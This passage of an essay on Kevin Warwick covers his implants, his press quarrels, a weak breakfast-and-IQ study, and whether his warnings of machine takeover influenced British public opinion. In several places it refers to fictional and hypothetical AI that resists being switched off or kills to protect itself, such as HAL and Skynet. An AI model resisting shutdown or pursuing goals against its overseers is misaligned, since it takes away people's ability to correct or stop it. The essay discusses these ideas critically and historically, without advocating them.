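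The crash is much weaker evidence for machine takeover. The robot ended up at the side of the road, and it did not resist anybody or work around an obstacle. To take over, a machine would have to pursue the wrong goal competently while people tried to stop it, and nothing in Warwick's laboratory came close to that.

### "Captain Cyborg"

Warwick and The Register more or less agree on how their quarrel began. The Register's reporter made four phone calls and sent two emails over four days but got no answer. Warwick said in the University of Reading interview that he had never heard of the site, put it low on his list of people to talk to, and never replied. He thought this had triggered the negative coverage. The Register maintained that it had doubted his claims from the start, and that academics in cybernetics then got in touch with evidence against him.

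The jokes came with a serious request, at least in the early years. In March 2001 The Register (2001) offered to revise "all the bad things we've said about him" if he would explain how his next implant was supposed to work, and asked to observe the experiment. By the time The Register published *Captain Cyborg plans to milk you, human scum* (2008), the nickname was a running joke, and the article's only news was that a reader had spotted him in *Scientific American*. Warwick took most of the coverage well, calling it "generally light hearted", though sometimes close to offensive. He said it had brought him invitations to speak at hackers' conferences as a "renegade sort of guy", which he rather liked.

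Another website, Kevin Warwick Watch, was devoted entirely to him. The London Review of Books called it "hilarious, if slightly unkind" and noted that it counted how often he mentioned his wife.

The more useful articles also criticised the reporters who quoted him. The Register's *Captain Cyborg's media monkey business back* described a BBC News Online story which said that the idea of an armed robot guard in Thailand had horrified British robotics experts, and which quoted Warwick as the expert. The Register also said that the BBC team had earlier promised to stop using him as a "quote machine", but that some of its best people had since left. Green, who co-edited the technology newsletter NTK, blamed the form of news stories. Unlike scientific papers, they usually don't set out a method and results, so an interested reader can't tell what Warwick did or how well it worked.

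Warwick told Newsweek that he liked publicity and that it helped him get funding, according to Techdirt's *Captain Cyborg Makes It To Newsweek* (2002). Techdirt did not object to that, but it accused him of making false claims to get publicity and thought the press should question them. According to Green's summary, Warwick defended himself in *I, Cyborg* by saying that he cared so much about science that he had to tell the public about it by any means he could.

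### Television, bacon and test scores

That defence is least convincing for his stories about intelligence tests. In August 2000 Warwick told newspapers that watching television could raise IQ, while classical music, orange juice and talking to friends could lower it. He had a book to publicise at the time, *QI: The Quest for Intelligence*.

The following year the *Daily Mail* reported his finding that a bacon sandwich could improve children's performance at school. According to The Register, the study divided fifty children aged eight to eleven into five groups of ten. Every day for a month, four of the groups ate a set breakfast: bacon sandwiches, egg on toast, cornflakes, or toast and orange juice. The fifth group ate whatever they normally did. The children took reasoning tests at the start, halfway through and at the end, and Warwick compared how much each group had improved.

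The Register called the experiment "worse than worthless" but gave little explanation. The main problem is that each group had only ten children, so two or three who slept badly or had seen similar puzzles before could change the ranking of the breakfasts. The headline also didn't match the result, because the children who had toast and orange juice improved the most and the bacon group came second. Oddly, orange juice had lowered scores in 2000 but was part of the winning breakfast in 2001. Warwick attributed the benefit to combining protein from foods like bacon with vitamins from fruit juice, though by The Register's account no group was assigned both.

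The Register thought the press was as much to blame as Warwick this time. But Warwick told reporters he believed this was the first scientific test of which breakfast foods boost intelligence, so the newspapers did not invent the scientific claim.

### The majority view since 2000

Colton's remark about the majority view in AI now reads very differently. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on the wording of the question, 38 to 51 per cent of them put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more.

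A committee could no longer dismiss the subject as the hobby of a few computer specialists. But a researcher who gives a takeover one chance in ten still expects that it won't happen, whereas *March of the Machines* predicted that machines would be in charge by 2050. Warwick was much closer to later opinion on whether the danger was serious than on how likely it was.

The change in expert opinion also doesn't strengthen his experiments. A smartcard would have opened the doors at Reading as well as his implant did, and ten children eating bacon sandwiches are too few to show anything about intelligence.

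## Did the coverage shape public ideas of machine takeover?

Warwick presented a few vivid images of machine takeover to large audiences, but there is very little evidence that they changed what people believed. Most of the images existed before he became famous, and none of the available surveys separates his influence from that of films or better-known scientists.

### Where the images came from

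Between 1995 and about 2011, Warwick repeatedly described a future like *The Terminator*, a network that nobody could switch off, and people living like farm animals.

In *The Terminator* (1984), a computer system called Skynet tries to exterminate the human race. Connor's 1995 report of Warwick's British Association talk said that an intelligent machine might not look like Arnold Schwarzenegger's android but could have "a similar killer instinct". Connor attributed this to Warwick without quotation marks, so the reference to the film may have been the reporter's addition. Warwick later made the comparison himself, telling Motherboard in an interview in about 2011 that if machines can outperform human intelligence and make their own decisions, "you're into the Terminator scenario". In The Engineer's *Cyborg pioneer Professor Kevin Warwick*, he said the dangers of that scenario "are real",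 and the interviewer pointed out that he had made a robot head look like the Terminator. Motherboard's introduction to its film about him lists *The Terminator* among his biggest influences.

Warwick's idea of a network that nobody can switch off owes less to cinema. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* the computer HAL kills astronauts after learning that they plan to disconnect it, and Skynet also fights to preserve itself. Warwick's 1997 example was the internet, which his readers already used and which was not defending itself. Swain reported him making the same point in 1998 about the computers that run the stock market. By the time of the Motherboard film he was saying more simply that people would one day turn on a machine and be unable to turn it off. This version is easier to remember, but it replaces a network that people depend on with a single machine that resists being turned off, which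 is much closer to HAL.

Warwick's comparison of people to farm animals came from his argument about how people treat less intelligent species. In his 1997 article he used it to warn about machines, telling readers to prepare for "human farms and maybe even human pets". *The Matrix*, in which machines use people as living batteries, came out two years later, so he can't have taken the idea from there. By 2008 he was also using the comparison to argue for implants, telling Scientific American that people who refused them would be "some sort of subspecies. Just like we have cows now".

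A professor could add the claim that a film's events might really happen. Salon opened its 1999 profile with the plot of *The Matrix*, suggested that this was just Hollywood science fiction, and answered: "Wrong, says Kevin Warwick". It then compared his department to the MIT Media Lab, a famous American technology laboratory. But journalists also connected science fiction with real research without Warwick. *You Are Cyborg* (Kunzru, 1997) opened with Frankenstein's monster and Schwarzenegger's steel forearm, and appeared in *Wired* three years before the magazine put Warwick on its cover.

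### The *Wired* cover and the scholars' readings

That cover, from February 2000, was titled "I, Robot". Otto (2008) analyses it as a literary critic would in *Dreaming of Cyborgs, Sex, and Catastrophe*. Warwick looks straight at the reader, and an X-ray image laid over his bare left arm reveals the RFID implant. His shirt matches the blue of the magazine's title, which Otto takes as a hint that Warwick is now "wired". Otto also associates the lit side of his face with the machine and the dark side with the drives of the biological body. The lighting is weak evidence for this last reading, since photographers often light portraits from the side.

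Otto is more convincing on the timing. In April 1999 *Wired* ran a black cover about the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. The computers didn't fail, and the January 2000 cover announced that the future was fun again. Warwick appeared on the next cover as what Otto calls a "poster-boy" and "prophet". The best-known picture of him therefore promoted human enhancement much more than it warned of machine takeover.

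Otto's main criticism is that Warwick's "rather mundane results" did not support the "utopian dreams" attached to them. His best example is the 2002 link between Warwick and his wife, Irena. Warwick wrote in *I, Cyborg* that the pulse he felt was "deliciously sexy" and that he shouted "Yes!" each time one arrived. Otto calls the exchange a rudimentary Morse code and points out that, by Warwick's own account, Irena was in pain. He doubts that two people whose experiences differed so much were close to communicating by thought alone.

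Otto argues that the dreams partly produced the results. The example doesn't quite support this, because the current reached Warwick's nerve whatever he hoped to feel. His hopes affected what he thought the pulse meant. Otto grants that this kind of research may one day help people who have had strokes or lost limbs.

Otto also finds science fiction in the way Warwick saw himself. Three days before surgeons removed the electrode array, Warwick wrote that he looked forward to being a cyborg again. He added the Terminator's line "I'll be back", though he also used the Terminator to describe what he feared. Otto compares Warwick to a comic-book hero who uses special powers to fight an evil empire of machines.

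*Is Kevin Warwick a Dandy?* (Wood, 2006) discusses Warwick's self-presentation. Wood, a design scholar, wrote it for a collection honouring the sociologist Felix Geyer, and he calls it light-hearted and says it contains no empirical work. He describes the original dandies as men who took enormous care over their appearance while seeming not to care what anyone thought. He considers a working professor an "unlikely" dandy, but says that Warwick's single-minded effort to turn himself into a cyborg, and his publicising of it, recall the type. The comparison is loose, since a dandy concealed his effort and Warwick let the BBC film his operation.

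Wood's more serious point is that the danger from machines depends more on how people connect them to society and the natural world than on how intelligent they are. He means this as a criticism of Warwick, but it is close to Warwick's own point about the internet.

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010), a scholar of religion, places Warwick in a larger movement. Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses promised that God would soon defeat evil and give the faithful perfect bodies in a new world. Geraci finds the same pattern, which he calls Apocalyptic AI, in popular books by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. In these books, the human body limits how fast people learn and then dies, technology inevitably produces vastly intelligent machines, and people escape death by "uploading", or copying their minds into machines.

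Geraci names Warwick as a supporting author, alongside Marvin Minsky and the AI researcher Hugo de Garis. He also notes a disagreement, which is that Warwick expects people to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains. Warwick shares the movement's impatience with the human brain and its confidence about where technology is going, but he fits the religious pattern only in part. The future in *March of the Machines* is a labour camp, not a paradise, and he told Motherboard that he was more interested in people living healthier lives than longer ones.

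The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui, of the University of Lausanne, studied Warwick for years. She told Scientific American that she had met people who were "very fascinated" by him and engineers who didn't think his work was real science. In February 2011 she and Warwick spoke to about 150 people at the British Museum. According to BioCentre's *Becoming Bionic*, Cerqui argued that technology is never morally neutral, that "upgrading" people is largely an illusion, and that other researchers consider Warwick peripheral. He replied that people had called his implant mad ten years earlier, and that nightclub customers now had implants.

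Aaron Parkhurst, then a doctoral student in anthropology, included a rare description of an audience in his account of that evening. Some people were delighted, others were shocked and anxious, and most were confused at some point about how to take in a technology they hadn't known existed. This is one observer's impression of people who had chosen to attend, and they were reacting to implants, not to machine takeover.

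### Do alarming stories help public debate?

The media scholar Goode defends dramatic stories about AI in *Life, but not as we know it* (2018). His defence might apply to Warwick, although Goode never mentions him. He agrees that people need accurate knowledge to debate AI, but thinks that knowledge alone won't interest them because the subject is technical and its future is even more abstract. He thinks people need "evocative stories" to catch their attention first, so critics who only try to remove the myth and emotion may be left without an audience. His examples include *The Terminator*, Google DeepMind's victory at the board game Go, and the warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

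The opposing view is that such stories do harm. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal warn in *Scary Robots* that exaggerated fears could stop people adopting useful systems, such as better medical diagnosis, and could lead to bad regulation. Goode accepts much of this. He says much popular coverage is misleading, and that talk of superintelligent machines draws attention away from who owns and controls the algorithms already in use. He also objects to stories that present the future as inevitable, because they give ordinary people little sense that they can help shape it. He does not test whether people who hear an alarming story go on to join a better debate.

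Warwick defended himself much as Goode defends the stories. He told The Engineer that saying something "a little bit confrontational" got people "arguing in the pub", and that he was happier to be in *The Sun* or *The Mirror* than in *The Times*. The British Museum evening partly supports him, since the audience could continue the argument with both speakers in a café afterwards. His 1997 article is much harder to defend on Goode's terms, because it left readers nothing to do about the future it predicted. He told them that the human reign would end before long and that they should enjoy being "top dog" while it lasted.

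### What the surveys can show

To show that Warwick changed public opinion, a researcher would have to compare people who had seen him with similar people who hadn't, preferably before and after a series such as the Christmas Lectures. Interviews could show what viewers remembered. Later programmes that clearly borrowed from him would show that he influenced the media, though not necessarily the public.

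Even a good baseline for public opinion is hard to find. In July 2000, five months before the lectures, the polling company MORI asked 1,025 British adults about the next fifty years. MORI's *Britain in the 21st Century* shows that 8 per cent expected flying cars and 14 per cent expected the discovery of extraterrestrial life. The list of possibilities included neither robots nor AI, although Warwick had by then been giving newspapers his warning for five years.

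The survey figure closest to Warwick's period of greatest fame appears in *Survey reveals that many believe that the robots are coming!* (2003), a notice in the trade journal *Industrial Robot*. More than one in five of 700 people believed that robots would one day take over the world. The notice appeared a year after Warwick's second implant, but the figure is weak evidence that coverage of him influenced this belief. The toy company behind the survey was promoting a humanoid called Pino, the notice doesn't explain how the company chose the 700 people, and there is no earlier figure for comparison.

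Later polls found similar or greater concern, but they asked different questions:

| Source | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) | AI threatens humanity's long-term survival | 36% |
| IBTimes UK's *Rise of the Terminator?* (undated) | Killer robots like those in films are likely or very likely | 62% |
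| Public First (undated) | An AI trying to take over or destroy civilisation is an important risk | 29% |

The 62 per cent figure is the least useful of these, because the question began by reminding people that films and television show intelligent robots killing humans. Their answers may reflect those portrayals more than any settled view of AI.

The best test is a survey by Cave and colleagues, though they did not design it with Warwick in mind. They asked 1,078 people, weighted to represent the British population, about eight common hopes and fears. One was that AI might let computers "become more powerful than us". Of those asked, 44 per cent had heard this in the media or in conversation, 45 per cent were concerned about it and 30 per cent thought it likely. Another was that AI might enhance human bodies until people became "more machine than human". Only 13 per cent had heard of that,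 the lowest figure of the eight, and 12 per cent thought it likely.

This survey result counts against any claim that Warwick had a large and lasting influence. Many people warned about powerful machines, but he was the British scientist most closely associated with becoming a cyborg. If the coverage of him had left a strong impression, the cyborg idea should have been better known. However, the survey came more than fifteen years after his implants, so it can't rule out an effect that faded.

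Children who watched the Christmas Lectures would have been in the survey's youngest group, aged 16 to 34, but awareness of the takeover idea did not differ significantly between age groups. Most of the youngest group had probably never seen the lectures, so this rough check would have detected only a very large effect.

There is scattered evidence that other people repeated Warwick's words. The German broadcaster DW's *The Weird Metamorphosis of Kevin Warwick, World's First Cyborg* (March 2002) reused the opening of his *Wired* essay, "I was born human". *A Real Life Terminator?* (2011), a Boston University blog post, repeated his warning about machines that people can't turn off and concluded that "we will just have to wait and see". Neither piece shows that readers believed what he said.

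One piece of evidence is a story from Moscow that Warwick repeats in *I, Cyborg*. Elena Kokurina, a Russian science journalist, told him that she had met a psychiatric hospital doctor at a party. Since mid-March 2002, when Warwick had his operation, the doctor had seen eleven patients with a two-inch scar below the wrist who said that an implant was doing strange things to their bodies. Warwick said he had hoped to affect how people thought around the world, though this "wasn't quite what I had expected". Otto thinks the patients were using Warwick's implant as a metaphor for their lack of control over their own lives. But Warwick heard the story second-hand, and psychiatrists had been recording delusions about being controlled by machines long before 2002.

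### Other likely causes

Fiction is a more obvious source of the takeover idea. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* staged a robot uprising in 1921, and *The Terminator* came out eleven years before Warwick's first reported warning. But when Cave and colleagues asked people to describe AI to a friend, only 14 mentioned fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*. This shows how difficult it would be to trace a belief to one film, let alone to one professor. Films may still be influential, because people often forget where they picked up an idea.

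Physical machines may also be frightening in themselves. Rodriguez (2017), in *Self-driving cars or predictive policing*, reported a Royal Society survey in which British people feared AI in household devices and cars more than AI in policing or medical diagnosis. Warwick's robots would have appealed to that fear, but almost any film about robots would have done the same.

Kurzweil's influence is much better documented than Warwick's. Geraci reports that the US Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in support of a nanotechnology bill, and that a 2007 congressional report cited his ideas. In Geraci's survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30 per cent had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book, and Moravec and Kurzweil were by far the most popular authors. Geraci recruited people through robotics websites, so they don't represent the public, but they were the sort of readers Warwick might have expected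 to reach. Hawking was far more famous than Kurzweil or Warwick. Warwick cited Hawking to Motherboard as an eminent scientist who had "said exactly the same thing" about the threat of machine takeover.

More recently, people have been able to judge AI by using it. A child who watched Warwick's lectures at the age of ten was about 35 by 2025, and had probably talked to a chatbot since. That year, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, reported the British public's views on eight specific uses of AI. On average, people thought the benefits outweighed their concerns for cancer detection, police facial recognition, loan assessment and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Concern was greater for driverless cars, mental health chatbots, robotic care assistants and decisions about welfare payments. People's views also varied with their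 politics, income and digital skills.
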